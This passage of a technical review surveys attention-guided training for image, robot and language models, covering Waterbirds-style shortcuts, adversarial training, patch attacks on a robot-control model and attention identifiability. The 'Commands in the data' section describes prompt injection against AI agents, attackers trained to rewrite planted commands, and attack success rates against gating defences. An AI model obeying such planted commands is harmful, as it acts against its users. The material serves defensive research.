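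Yang didn't run the control with wrong targets for every image. Inverting 15% of the maps lowered accuracy by less than a point, so the method tolerates some errors. Regularisation seems an unlikely explanation for a 44-point gain here, since the labels don't favour the bird, but the control would be easy to run.

The test images also show the same two kinds of background as the training images, only in new pairings with the birds, and the background words name both kinds in advance. The validation set, which Yang used to choose every method's settings, has both kinds of bird on both backgrounds too. The result therefore shows only that R4RR can break a known link between label and scene.

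The gain is smaller on RedMeat, a set of five meat dishes with messier training photographs. R4RR raised accuracy on the worst class from 48.0% to 60.9% (standard deviation 3.4), while AFR reached 58.2%. A linear classifier on CLIP's features did worse than R4RR on the worst class but had a higher average over the five classes (76.6% against 73.2%).

### Much better maps, slightly better accuracy

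Segmentation masks, which outline the object exactly, should make better targets than a vision-language model's guess. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, use them to train Grad-CAM maps. Their loss is the average of the map outside the mask minus its average inside:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda(\beta - \alpha)$$

If the map averages 0.5 on the background (β) and 0.3 on the object (α), the penalty, β − α, is 0.2. A map that covers the whole object and nothing else gives the minimum, −1. The penalty also trains the model to cover parts of the object it has missed, which a penalty on the background alone would not do.

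They trained six kinds of classifier on breast ultrasound images, pets and flowers, and compared masks with maps from CLIP. Averaging their 18 results for each kind of training gives the following, where overlap is the area shared by map and mask divided by the area that either covers:

| Training | Overlap with the object | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attention loss | 7% | 85.6% |
| Target maps from CLIP | 5% | 87.5% |
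| Segmentation masks | 61% | 88.7% |

The CLIP maps were so fragmentary that training on them slightly reduced the overlap, but it still produced well over half of the accuracy gain. Hundal and colleagues conclude that attention supervision mainly improves the maps' quality. The result resembles those from the wrong-target tests of HINT and SCR, although the CLIP maps weren't designed to be wrong.

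The maps became more faithful as well as better placed. When Hundal and colleagues blacked out pixels in order of their map values, the mask-trained models lost confidence faster than those trained on CLIP maps. The area under the confidence curve was 39% smaller than for the models trained on CLIP maps and 13.6% smaller than for models with no attention loss.

None of this tests whether the models ignore misleading backgrounds. The test photographs came from the same collections as the training ones, so any link between a pet breed and its usual surroundings held in both, and a classifier could have relied on the sofa behind a cat without losing accuracy. In a further experiment, agents trained by reinforcement learning to play short scenarios in a version of Doom also had better attention maps, but no statistically significant gain in score.

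### Backgrounds in adversarial training

Adversarial training can shift a model's attention towards the background. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, found this in a variant called UIAT, which uses inverse adversarial examples, images perturbed to make the classifier more confident in the right answer. UIAT trains the model to give an attacked image the same class probabilities as its inverse adversarial example.

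On a subset of ImageNet, stronger inverse perturbations made UIAT's map overlap more with the background, and the increase was larger than for ordinary adversarial training. "Background" here means the area that a class activation map leaves dark on the clean image, so it may include part of the animal. Training with stronger inverse perturbations also raised accuracy under AutoAttack on the training images from 61.45% to 65.28%, but lowered it on test images from 52.07% to 50.85%. This is consistent with the model learning cues specific to its training images, whether or not those cues lie in the background.

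The remedy, DHAT, subtracts the background's contribution from the target. Suppose an inverse example of a sheep gets scores of 6 for "sheep" and 2 for "cow", and the grass alone gets 4 and 1. Subtracting leaves 2 and 1, so the target's confidence in "sheep" drops from 98% to 73%. A second loss term penalizes scores that point in the same direction as the background's alone.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* that backgrounds sometimes help, contrary to DHAT's assumption that they never do. They removed the backgrounds from 50 photographs of each ImageNet class. Accuracy fell substantially for many classes and barely changed or rose for others. Their method, HICAT, therefore estimates a fraction w for each image and subtracts only that fraction of the background's scores. With w at 0.5, the sheep's target scores would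 be 4 and 1.5, which give a confidence of 92%.

| Accuracy under AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| UIAT | 52.17% | 40.18% |
| DHAT | 53.10% | 41.70% |
| HICAT | 54.56% | 42.85% |

These gains are small, but they hold up under AutoAttack. HICAT also raises clean accuracy over DHAT, by 1.2 points on ImageNet.

It is less clear that HICAT can tell useful context from useless context. To estimate w, a separate classifier looks at the full image and at a copy with the object replaced by noise. With p for its confidence in the right class on the full image and p′ for its confidence on the copy, the score is

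$$b = \frac{[p-p']_+ - [p'-p]_+}{[p-p']_+ + [p'-p]_+ + \xi}$$

where [·]₊ sets negative values to zero and ξ is a tiny constant. Only one of the two differences can be positive, so b is almost always close to +1 or −1. If the classifier is 90% confident in "sheep" on the full photograph, b is about +1 whether its confidence on the grass alone is 60% or 1%. Luo and colleagues read +1 as a sign of helpful or neutral context, and w = (1 − b)/2 is then zero. But the score mainly shows that removing the sheep hurts. HICAT may beat DHAT partly because it subtracts less from most images. Individual weights did work better than one average weight for each class (54.56% against 53.73%), so the estimate carries some information.

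### A patch on the robot's table

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, controls a robot by turning camera images and an instruction, such as "put the mug on the plate", into movements of the arm and gripper. In OpenVLA, a widely used open model, the action tokens that determine these movements get visual information by attending to the image tokens. Mistakes can build up because a wrong movement changes the images the model receives next.

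An attacker who can't alter the camera's pixels could still leave a printed pattern on the table. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) designed a pattern that draws the action tokens' attention. When the pattern covered 5% of the camera image in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, OpenVLA failed every time.

Their defence, SARF, has a teacher and a student. The teacher is a frozen model that sees the clean scene, and the student sees a perturbed one. Only the student's image encoder learns. The attention weights belong to the frozen language model behind it, so training can correct them only by changing the image features that reach it. The loss has three parts:

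$$L = 0.5\,L_{\text{feat}} + 1.0\,L_{\text{att}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{geo}}$$

The first part, feature anchoring, is one minus the average cosine similarity between the student's and the teacher's features for each image patch. It keeps the encoder from forgetting what it knew. The second is the attention loss, which averages a Jensen-Shannon divergence over H heads and the set Q of action tokens:

$$L_{\text{att}} = \frac{1}{H|Q|} \sum_{h} \sum_{q \in Q} \text{JSD}\left(P_T^{h,q} \,\|\, P_S^{h,q}\right)$$

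P_T and P_S are the teacher's and the student's attention over the image tokens. Unlike in TGA-ZSR, the map consists of real attention weights, and includes only those of the tokens that control the robot's movement.

The third part preserves the relations between patches that matter for the instruction. G_ij is the cosine similarity of the features of patches i and j, and m_i is the largest attention weight that any word of the instruction has on patch i in the teacher:

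$$L_{\text{geo}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij} \left(G^S_{ij} - G^T_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = (m_i m_j)^2$$

If m is 0.9 for a patch on the mug, 0.8 for a patch on the gripper and 0.1 for a patch on the wall, the mug-gripper pair gets 64 times the weight of the mug-wall pair. A glass in the arm's path that the instruction doesn't mention would also get little weight, although feature anchoring still applies to it.

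These are failure rates averaged over the four groups of LIBERO tasks. The earlier defence matches the overall features of clean and patched images.

| Failure rate | No defence | Earlier defence | SARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.2% | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| Random pattern | 49.5% | 27.2% | 24.6% |
| Patch from an earlier attack | 100% | 65.8% | 27.4% |
| Attention-drawing patch | 100% | 96.6% | 28.6% |

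Unlike in TGA-ZSR, most of the protection comes from the attention loss on attacked images. On one group of tasks, the robot failed under attack 17.0% of the time with the full method, 87.5% without the attention loss, and 35.8% without the third part. Without feature anchoring, it failed 31.6% of the time even with no patch present, compared with 14.4% for the full method.

Zhang and colleagues also made a new attention-drawing patch against the finished SARF model, which is better practice than reusing an old one. The 28.6% in the table is for that patch. But the new patch is still designed mainly to attract attention, which SARF trains the model to resist. It caused only four points more failures than a random pattern, so either the defence is very strong or the search failed to find a stronger patch. A patch designed to change the robot's movements without changing its attention would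 be a harder test. Two earlier attacks target the movements, and SARF failed about 26% of the time under each, but the report of those tests doesn't mention new patches made against SARF.

On a real robot arm, a printed patch cut the undefended model's success rate over three tasks from 72% to 23%. With the same patch, SARF reached 65% and the earlier defence 41%. Zhang and colleagues don't report SARF's success rate on the real arm without a patch.

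All the distractors in these tests are patches. Zhang and colleagues leave natural clutter, such as a second mug beside the target mug, to future work.

### Turning down whatever seems irrelevant

*DIVA* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested robots on clutter without training them on it. DIVA has no target map. A small added network compares each image patch with the instruction and gives the patch a relevance α between 0 and 1. DIVA multiplies the patch's token by α before the language model receives it. In every layer, it also multiplies tokens with a relevance below 0.3 by 1 − 0.5(1 − α). A patch with a relevance of 0.1 enters at a tenth of its strength and loses another 45% at each layer, though the layers can also add to it.

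The relevance network learns from the robot's ordinary training, which penalises movements that differ from a human operator's. An extra penalty, (mean α − 0.4)², keeps the network from marking everything as relevant.

On standard LIBERO tasks, success rose from 96.6% to 98.0%. LIBERO-Plus changes the same tasks in 10,030 ways, none of which DIVA saw in training:

| Success on LIBERO-Plus | OpenVLA-OFT | With DIVA |
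|---|---|---|
| Added or moved objects | 74.2% | 76.3% |
| New background textures | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| New camera position | 56.4% | 62.4% |
| All seven kinds of change | 69.6% | 72.6% |

DIVA starts from OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA. It improves results modestly when objects are added or moved, but its largest gain is for a change unrelated to distractors. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the baseline here is the published OpenVLA-OFT model, whereas Feng and colleagues trained their own for the ablations on standard tasks. On a real arm, DIVA completed more of its 25 trials than OpenVLA-OFT on every task, both with unfamiliar objects nearby and with a new tabletop.

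Their ablations give some of the clearest evidence that seemingly irrelevant content can matter. Lowering the average relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, with a lower threshold to match, reduced success on standard LIBERO to 96.0%, below their own baseline of 96.5%. Raising it to 0.8 still gave 97.0%, so discarding too much context did more harm than leaving some distraction in. When the relevance network received the image but not the instruction, success fell from 97.6% to 91.8% on tasks where two identical bowls differ only in their position relative to other objects. The robot needs those objects to identify the right bowl, even though it never touches them.

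### Commands in the data

Planted instructions differ from backgrounds and distracting objects because the model may have to read a command without obeying it. An assistant that ignored an email entirely would be safe from commands in it but unable to summarise it.

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, address this in language models that take only text. The software around the model marks each token as trusted (the user's request), untrusted (a web page or email) or part of the conversation's formatting. Each attention head then learns a gate for each pair of token types:

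$$\tilde{a} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^{\mathsf{T}}}{\sqrt{d}} + \log \sigma(g)\right)$$

The sigmoid σ turns the learned number g into a factor between 0 and 1. Adding the logarithm of this factor inside the softmax multiplies the attention weight by the factor before the weights are rescaled. If a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and a planted command, gates of 1 for the request and 0.1 for the command change the shares to 91% and 9%. Another head can keep its gate open and still attend to the email.

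The training examples pair a user's request with a planted command, and the model learns to prefer the response that follows the user, without being given a target attention map. For Llama-3.3-70B, training adjusts only 46,080 parameters, compared with 349 million for SecAlign, a rival defence that fine-tunes the model more broadly on the same kind of data.

Against the fixed attacks of AgentDojo, a set of office and travel tasks for AI agents, the gates cut the attackers' success on Llama from 23.1% to 0.9%. A harder test used a second language model that learned by trial and error to rewrite commands until they worked. The table gives the highest success rate that any of these attackers reached:

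| Defence | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% |
| SecAlign | 85% | 82% |
| Attention gates | 10% | 1% |

The low figures partly reflect how hard it was to train an attacker. The attacker trained against the gates on GPT-OSS succeeded only 3.2% of the time during training, so it had few successes to learn from. It ended up weaker against the gates than an attacker trained on SecAlign. Sparse rewards, like masked gradients, can make a defense look stronger than it is.

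An attack with full access to the model avoids that problem. It reached a 50% success rate against the gates on GPT-OSS, using about three times as much computation as it needed without them. Shilov and colleagues stress that attackers can adapt after seeing a defence, so no finite set of tests can establish security. They claim only that their model is harder to attack than the alternatives, not that a capable and determined attacker would fail.

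The gates were tested on distractors that differed more from their training data than was the case for most of the image methods. Training used short, single requests, while the tests included multi-step tasks with tools, and planted commands optimised to succeed. One likely reason the gates generalised is that they depend on where a token came from, which the surrounding software supplies, so the model doesn't have to recognise a planted command by its content.

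That is also the main weakness, because outside content sometimes contains instructions the user wants followed. Shilov and colleagues give the example of installing a software package. On AgentDyn, another set of agent tasks, the gates lowered Llama's success rate without an attack from 33.7% to 18.3%, while SecAlign raised it to 41.7%. Tasks that depend on instructions in outside content may explain the drop, though the published results don't establish the cause.

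A model that learns to ignore planted commands may also fail to report them. Asked to summarise emails and flag suspicious instructions, GPT-OSS flagged 11.0% of those instructions without the gates and 3.1% with them. Most heads had learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority had learned to attend more. With only that minority's gates switched on, the model flagged 28.2% and obeyed the planted commands no more often than it did with all the gates on.

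Nobody has shown that the same gates work on images. The software could mark a whole photograph as untrusted, and the model could read a sign in it without obeying the sign. But a robot told to follow the signs to the exit has to obey some of the text it sees, and a single label for the whole camera image would apply equally to the exit sign and a command taped beside it.

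## Can a model satisfy an attention loss without changing what it relies on?

An attention loss measures where an attention map places its weight. Researchers use it to make answers depend on the evidence, but a model can lower the loss without relying on the evidence any more than before. For example, the shortcut model of Belsare and colleagues located the right squares but still ignored their positions. Other examples follow from the way attention works.

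### Different weights, same output

Suppose a head attends to two tokens, one for a dog and one for the grass behind it, and both have the value vector (2, 1). With weights of (0.9, 0.1), the output is 0.9 × (2, 1) + 0.1 × (2, 1) = (2, 1), and weights of (0.1, 0.9) give the same result. An attention loss that targets the dog is low for the first weights and high for the second, but the rest of the network receives the same output in both cases.

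Different attention weights can give the same output even when the values differ. Suppose the values are single numbers, with 2 for the dog, 1 for the grass and 3 for a fence. Weights of (0.1, 0.45, 0.45) and (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) both give an output of 2, because the dog's value is the average of the other two.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, worked out when this freedom exists. They call a head's attention weights identifiable if its output determines them uniquely. An alternative set of weights a + ã gives the same output as a if

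$$\tilde{a}\,T = 0, \qquad \sum_i \tilde{a}_i = 0, \qquad \tilde{a}_i \ge -a_i$$

Each row of T is one token's value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. The first condition keeps the output fixed, the second keeps the sum of the weights at one, and the third keeps every weight nonnegative. With n tokens and value vectors of length d, the first two conditions leave at least n − d − 1 independent directions in which the weights can change. The softmax makes every weight positive, so the weights can normally move at least a little in each of these directions, though very little if the move would reduce a weight already close to zero.

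The freedom therefore depends on input length. In the language model BERT, d is 64, so the freedom starts at 66 tokens. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens and a d of 128, which leaves at least 447 free directions per head. The CLIP encoder in TGA-ZSR has only 50 tokens (49 patches and one extra), fewer than its d of 64, so the result doesn't guarantee any freedom there. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) also concludes that the problem is real for relatively long inputs.

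Brunner and colleagues also propose a correction, effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. On Wikipedia text, BERT's raw and effective attention were identical below 64 tokens and increasingly different as the text grew to 128. BERT's middle layers seemed to attend heavily to the tokens that separate sentences, but this peak disappeared in effective attention. Much of what an attention loss changes in the raw weights could therefore have no effect on the output. Applying the loss to effective attention would avoid this, but because effective attention can be negative, the loss would need an L2 distance instead of a KL divergence.

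The result is limited partly because it concerns a single input, whereas robustness depends on what happens when the input changes. If an attacker adds (1, 0) to the value of the grass in the example with two equal values, the output becomes (2.1, 1) with weights of 0.9 on the dog and 0.1 on the grass, but (2.9, 1) with those weights swapped. The better map makes the head nine times less sensitive to the grass, although the two outputs were identical before the attack. The improvement would be only cosmetic if any change to the grass also changed the dog's token.

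The other reason is that a model's attention weights can't vary freely. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the dimension of the key vectors matters as well. In LLaVA, a token's query and the head's output each have 128 numbers. If the keys and values stay fixed, changing the query will almost always change the output too. To use the free directions, training would have to change the keys, and the same parameters have to work for every image. The proof therefore shows that the free directions exist, but not how far training moves along them.

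### Evidence tokens that carry the distractor

By the time a late layer attends to a patch's token, earlier layers have added information from other tokens to it. Write e for the information that started in the evidence and d for the information that started in a distractor. Suppose an earlier layer leaves the two tokens as

$$h_e = 0.6e + 0.4d, \qquad h_d = 0.2e + 0.8d$$

A later head that attends equally to the two tokens outputs 0.4e + 0.6d. If an attention loss moves its weights to (0.9, 0.1), the output becomes 0.56e + 0.44d. Even with all the weight on the evidence token, the output is 0.6e + 0.4d. Raising the evidence token's share of attention from 50% to 100% therefore reduces the distractor's contribution only from 60% to 40%.

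Training can cancel even this improvement. If the earlier layer changes so that h_e is 0.4e + 0.6d, the perfect map passes on the same mixture as before the attention loss. The task loss may encourage this change when the distractor helps predict the training labels, as water does for waterbirds. A model that loses the distractor's information in one layer can then lower its task loss by recovering it in another.

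Brunner and colleagues found strong mixing between tokens in BERT. They used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributed to each token's vector in later layers. A token's own word contributed less with every layer, though it usually remained the largest single contributor. Most of the rest came from nearby words. A simple lookup could still often recover the original word from the vector, although less reliably in the last layers. If image models behave the same way, distractors next to the evidence should contribute more to the evidence's token than distant ones do, but that remains to be tested.

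Such mixing can happen at many points in a vision-language model. In LLaVA, every patch can attend to every other patch throughout the image encoder, before the language model receives any of them. Inside the language model, later image tokens can attend to earlier ones. Attention losses for these models mostly constrain the attention weights from answer words to image tokens, and they do not limit how information moves between image tokens.

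### What a text-guided map leaves free

TGA-ZSR's map has a different weakness because it only measures how similar each patch is to a text. The encoder describes an image with 49 patches of 512 numbers each, or 25,088 numbers in total. The map for one text fixes 49 combinations of these numbers, or 0.2%, and at most 48 after normalisation removes the map's overall scale. Each patch's feature can move in the 511 directions at right angles to the text vector without changing the map.

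Some of those movements change the answer. Suppose that in three dimensions, the text vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 0) and the one for "truck" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). A patch with the feature (0.5, 0, 0.2) has a similarity of 0.5 to "dog" and 0.3 to "truck". If an attack moves the feature to (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), the similarity to "truck" rises to 0.7, so the patch now matches "truck" better. The similarity to "dog" is still 0.5, so the attention map for "dog" doesn't change.

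Comp-TGA uses two texts, but it still constrains only one number per patch, because it multiplies the class score by one minus the "not a dog" score. A patch that scores 0.8 on the class map and 0.2 on the "not a dog" map has a combined score of 0.64, and so does a patch that scores 0.64 and 0.

The count exaggerates the encoder's freedom because it applies to one image at a time, while the same encoder has to process all of them. Photographs of trucks constrain the "truck" direction, and the cross-entropy loss penalises the encoder when a photograph of a dog matches "truck" too well. But Tiny-ImageNet has only 200 classes, so their text vectors can cover at most 200 of the 512 directions. Classes that appear only in the test can depend on the remaining directions.

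The map and the label also come from different tokens. Yu and colleagues compute the map from the image features before CLIP's pooling step. In CLIP's vision transformers, that step keeps the final feature of one extra token, the summary token, and discards those of the patches. If CLIP averaged the patch features instead, the mean of the unnormalised map would equal the image's similarity to the text, apart from a scaling factor, so holding the map fixed would also fix the "dog" score. With a summary token, a fixed map doesn't guarantee a fixed score.

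The summary token gathers information from the patches inside the network, but the patches' final features are computed too late to reach it. Replacing every final patch feature of an attacked image with its clean counterpart would therefore restore the map completely but leave the wrong label unchanged. Even a loss on all 25,088 numbers in those features would not directly constrain the prediction.

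The loss on the map can still affect the label indirectly. Its gradient changes all the earlier layers, which feed the summary token, and the final layer applies the same parameters to every token. This indirect effect must be large, since adding the clean-image constraint to Comp-TGA raised its accuracy under PGD from 30.69% to 44.46%. However, the loss doesn't ensure that changes that stabilise the patches also stabilise the summary token.

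### How far the image vectors moved

Cui and colleagues measured the vector that CLIP does use for its prediction, and TGA-ZSR's had drifted furthest from the original on clean images. They also attacked the images with a budget of 2/255 and measured the squared distance between each fine-tuned model's vector for the attacked image and the original CLIP's vector for the clean one. They counted how many images each fine-tuned model classified correctly under attack, out of those the original CLIP classified correctly when clean. The results are averages over 15 datasets, with 500 images from each.

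| Model | Distance, clean image | Distance, attacked image | Correct answers kept under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 0.161 | 0.194 | 39.70% |
| TRAG | 0.242 | 0.271 | 46.26% |
| PMG-AFT | 0.354 | 0.381 | 42.58% |
| TeCoA | 0.444 | 0.476 | 34.50% |
| AGFT | 0.599 | 0.613 | 44.97% |
| TGA-ZSR | 0.663 | 0.695 | 36.73% |

TGA-ZSR's distance of 0.695 corresponds to an angle of about 49 degrees between the two vectors, while FARE's distance of 0.194 corresponds to about 25 degrees. The attack adds about 0.03 to each distance, so nearly all of the difference between the methods comes from fine-tuning. This fits their losses, since FARE's loss acts on the whole image vector and TGA-ZSR's acts on one number per patch.

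Moving the image vectors a long way is not always harmful. AGFT's vectors moved almost as far as TGA-ZSR's, yet AGFT kept eight points more of the correct answers. FARE's vectors moved much less than AGFT's, but it kept fewer correct answers. Direction matters because, as Cui and colleagues point out, moving an image vector by Δr changes its similarity to a text with vector s(t) only by s(t) · Δr.

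A rough calculation shows how strongly movement along the free directions can distort the model's predictions. A distance of 0.695 is a movement of length 0.83. In a random direction in 512 dimensions, that would typically change the similarity to any given text by about 0.037. CLIP multiplies similarities by 100 before the softmax, so if the similarity to one label rises by that much and the others stay the same, that label's odds rise about fortyfold.

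The measurement is consistent with the argument from dimensions but doesn't prove it. It covers whole-image vectors, not patch features, and doesn't show how closely the same model's maps matched the original ones.

### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

NLP researchers had already debated whether attention weights show why a model gave its answer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention weights for two properties they thought a faithful explanation should have.

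The first is consistency, meaning that words with high attention should also be important by other measures. The other measures they used were gradients and the change in the prediction when a word is left out. Their main models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions before a single attention layer weights the results. They compared the word rankings from attention with those from the other measures using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey.

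The other measures may not be the right standard. Jain and Wallace say that gradients and leaving words out are insufficient for interpreting a model, but they prefer these measures because their meaning is clear. Their results also suggest that the mismatch arises because each attended vector in the recurrent network already contains information from the surrounding words, so attention to a vector isn't the same as attention to its word. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, attention's correlation with gradients was about 0.65 on both datasets, though the two encoders differ in other ways. Brunner and colleagues later measured what looks like the same mixing in BERT.

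The second property is exclusivity. If the weights explain the answer, very different weights should give a different answer. Jain and Wallace took a negative film review in which the model attended strongly to the word "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave the same score, 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the score by only 0.006. In their view, the two sets of weights can't both explain the prediction, because they attribute it to different words.

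Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that this test sets each attention weight independently, whereas a model computes its weights for every text from the same parameters. Weights that work for one review may therefore not be weights that any trained model could produce.

A fairer test is to train a whole model to have different attention and the same predictions. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes this approach and repeats it. In outline, the loss is

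$$L = D(\hat{y}, \hat{y}_{\text{base}}) - \lambda \, D(\hat{\alpha}, \hat{\alpha}_{\text{base}})$$

where ŷ is the new model's prediction, α̂ is its attention, and "base" marks the original model. This is an attention loss with the sign reversed, because it rewards distance from the original map. On classification tasks, it produced models with very different attention and similar outputs. It failed to do so on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

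For attention losses, this test matters more than the question of what counts as an explanation, because it shows that ordinary training can change attention a great deal while barely changing what a classifier predicts. On other tasks, the search failed to find such an alternative, which is mildly encouraging for visual question answering, where the answer often depends on one particular object. However, a failed search doesn't prove that no alternative exists, and Jain and Wallace limit their conclusion mainly to recurrent networks.

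### Steering without forcing

An attention loss can be useful even if a model could satisfy it without changing what it relies on. Training starts from particular parameters and takes small steps, so it reaches only some of the possible solutions, and the loss can influence which ones.

One way it does this is through the gradients of the task loss. A head's output is o = Σ α_j v_j, so the gradient with respect to a token's value vector is

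$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial v_j} = \alpha_j \, \frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial o}$$

An attention map can affect what a model learns to use even when it doesn't change the current output. In the example with equal values, weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give the same output, but the first set sends nine times as much gradient to the dog's value as to the grass's, and the second does the reverse. Over many steps with the first set, training on the task changes the dog's features more than the grass's, and the values stop being equal.

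This would explain why the target sometimes matters so much. EASE did worse with boxes in random places than with no attention loss, and R4RR more than doubled worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds100. Neither result makes sense if the losses changed only the maps.

Steering attention works best when it doesn't conflict with the task loss. If attending to the dog and attending to the grass lead to equally good training predictions, a weak attention loss can determine which one the model attends to. If the grass predicts the label better, the model can reduce its task loss by bringing information about the grass back in through an earlier layer.

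### Interventions that can tell

An attention map alone doesn't show whether a model uses the evidence or has only learned to produce the right map. Researchers can test this by intervening and checking how the answer changes, although each kind of intervention misses different cases.

| Intervention | If the model relies on the evidence | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the evidence, then another region of the same size | Accuracy falls much more in the first case | Masked images look unlike the training images |
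| Swap the evidence for an object that changes the correct answer | The answer changes to match | The model may use the right object but a wrong rule |
| Swap the distractor and keep the evidence | The answer stays the same | Other distractors may still work |
| Suppress attention to the evidence in one layer or in all of them | Accuracy falls | The information may arrive through other tokens or layers |

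Swapping the distractor in the image is the best test for mixing, because it changes the distractor's information before any layer can copy it. Suppressing attention to the distractor in a late layer is much less revealing. In the earlier example, the output would still be 0.6e + 0.4d, because the distractor also contributes through the evidence token. Suppressing attention to the evidence is useful for finding maps that don't matter. If the answer stays the same when the weights on the evidence are zero, the head's good map wasn't needed for that answer. The tests of EASE combined masking and suppression. Suppressing attention in one layer had a much smaller effect, which showed that most of the evidence was arriving by other routes.

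TGA-ZSR needs a test in which the attention map and the label can vary independently. Yu and colleagues ran an adaptive attack tailored to each method's structure and training objective. It lowered TGA-ZSR's average accuracy from 42.09% under PGD to 39.55%, and PMG-AFT's from 32.51% to 29.82%. TeCoA's scores on all 16 datasets are the same as under ordinary PGD, so the attack seems to have added nothing there. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may need refinement.

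Accuracy under an attack, however strong, doesn't show how the map changed. Researchers could simply compute the map for every attacked image that the model gets wrong and compare it with the map for the clean image. If the maps of misclassified images have moved no further than those of correctly classified ones, a stable map offers no protection. If they have moved much further, researchers would still need to restore the map and check whether this corrects the label. Restoring the final patch features of CLIP's vision transformer can't correct the label.

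## What do methods that leave attention alone achieve?

An attention loss is worth using only if simpler training can't achieve the same result. Other researchers have tried to make the same kinds of model harder to fool without setting a target for the model's attention, by holding CLIP's image vectors fixed, training a language model on attacked images, or adding distractors to the training pictures.

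### Which movements of an image vector matter

Fine-tuning and an attack together move an image's vector by Δr. How much this changes the image's match with a text depends on the direction of Δr as well as its length. Cui and colleagues use this to compare the two usual ways of keeping a fine-tuned CLIP close to the original.

Feature matching, the approach behind FARE, in its simplest form penalises the squared length of the movement:

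$$L_{\text{feature}} = \|\Delta r\|_2^2$$

The penalty for a movement of 0.1 is 0.01 in every direction, whether the movement makes a dog look like a wolf or changes something that no text describes.

Prediction matching, which PMG-AFT and AGFT use, penalises changes in the class probabilities. For small movements, the penalty is approximately

$$L_{\text{prediction}} \approx \frac{1}{4\tau^2} \sum_{i,j} p_i \, p_j \left((s_i - s_j) \cdot \Delta r\right)^2$$

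where p_i is the original CLIP's probability for candidate text i on the clean image, s_i is that text's vector, and τ is the temperature of CLIP's softmax. A movement costs something only if it changes the gap between two candidate texts, and each pair counts in proportion to the product of its probabilities. Suppose CLIP gives "dog" 0.90, "wolf" 0.09 and "truck" 0.01. The products are 0.081 for dog and wolf, 0.009 for dog and truck, and 0.0009 for wolf and truck. Changing the gap between dog and wolf therefore costs nine times as much as an equal change between dog and truck. A movement that affects only the match with "violin", which isn't on the list, costs nothing.

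Cui and colleagues scored how evenly each penalty weights different directions, with 1 meaning equal weight in all of them. Feature matching scores 1 by definition. Prediction matching averages 0.026, equivalent to covering only about 13 of CLIP's 512 directions. The formula for this score holds only for small movements, but an exact calculation for the movements that occurred in training gave only a slightly higher value, 0.031.

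In these terms, TGA-ZSR's map loss is narrower still, since it constrains only one direction per patch.

### Asking the text encoder for directions

TRAG, the method Cui and colleagues propose, takes its directions from CLIP's text encoder. It starts from the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, called anchors. For each name, it calculates how the text vector would respond to small changes in the embeddings of the name's tokens. A singular value decomposition turns these responses into a set of directions u_k, each with a strength σ_k. The penalty for anchor j, whose name has n_j tokens, is

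$$\Delta r^{\mathsf{T}} W_j \, \Delta r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_j}} \sum_k \sigma_k \, (u_k \cdot \Delta r)^2$$

The assumption is that directions in which the text vector moves easily are likely to separate one meaning from another. This may not hold, since a slightly altered embedding need not correspond to any real word.

Using σ as the weight minimizes the error for a fixed total weight. Suppose a text responds in two directions with strengths σ of 3 and 1, and the penalty weights must sum to 2. For a movement with a penalty of at most 1, the average worst-case squared error in similarity is the sum over the two directions of σ² divided by the weight. Equal weights give 9/1 + 1/1 = 10. Weights proportional to σ², 1.8 and 0.2, give 5 + 5 = 10. Weights proportional to σ, 1.5 and 0.5, give the minimum, 6 + 2 = 8.

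TRAG then averages the anchors' penalties for each image, giving more weight to names that are more similar to the clean image under the original CLIP. It scales the result to the same total weight as feature matching and adds it to TeCoA's classification loss.

These are average accuracies over 16 datasets with a budget of 2/255. They come from the same re-test in which TGA-ZSR lost its original lead. The rows with "labels" use TRAG's training procedure with a simpler penalty.

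| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.60% | 0.35% |
| TGA-ZSR | 52.57% | 29.32% |
| FARE | 57.09% | 29.34% |
| AGFT | 56.35% | 33.60% |
| Labels and prediction matching | 54.81% | 34.91% |
| Labels and feature matching | 58.69% | 34.44% |
| TRAG, directions shuffled among anchors | 58.83% | 34.76% |
| TRAG | 59.60% | 35.09% |

TRAG is the best of the fine-tuned models on both measures, but its elaborate penalty improves on plain feature matching by less than a point. Shuffling the directions, so that each anchor gets those of another, works like a control target. It lowers clean accuracy by 0.8 points and robust accuracy by 0.3, so the right directions help a little.

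Plain feature matching scores about six points higher than TGA-ZSR on clean images and five points higher on attacked ones, without using an attention map. Part of that lead may come from the training procedure, because TRAG and its simpler versions train on five-step attacks, while TGA-ZSR's published recipe uses two steps.

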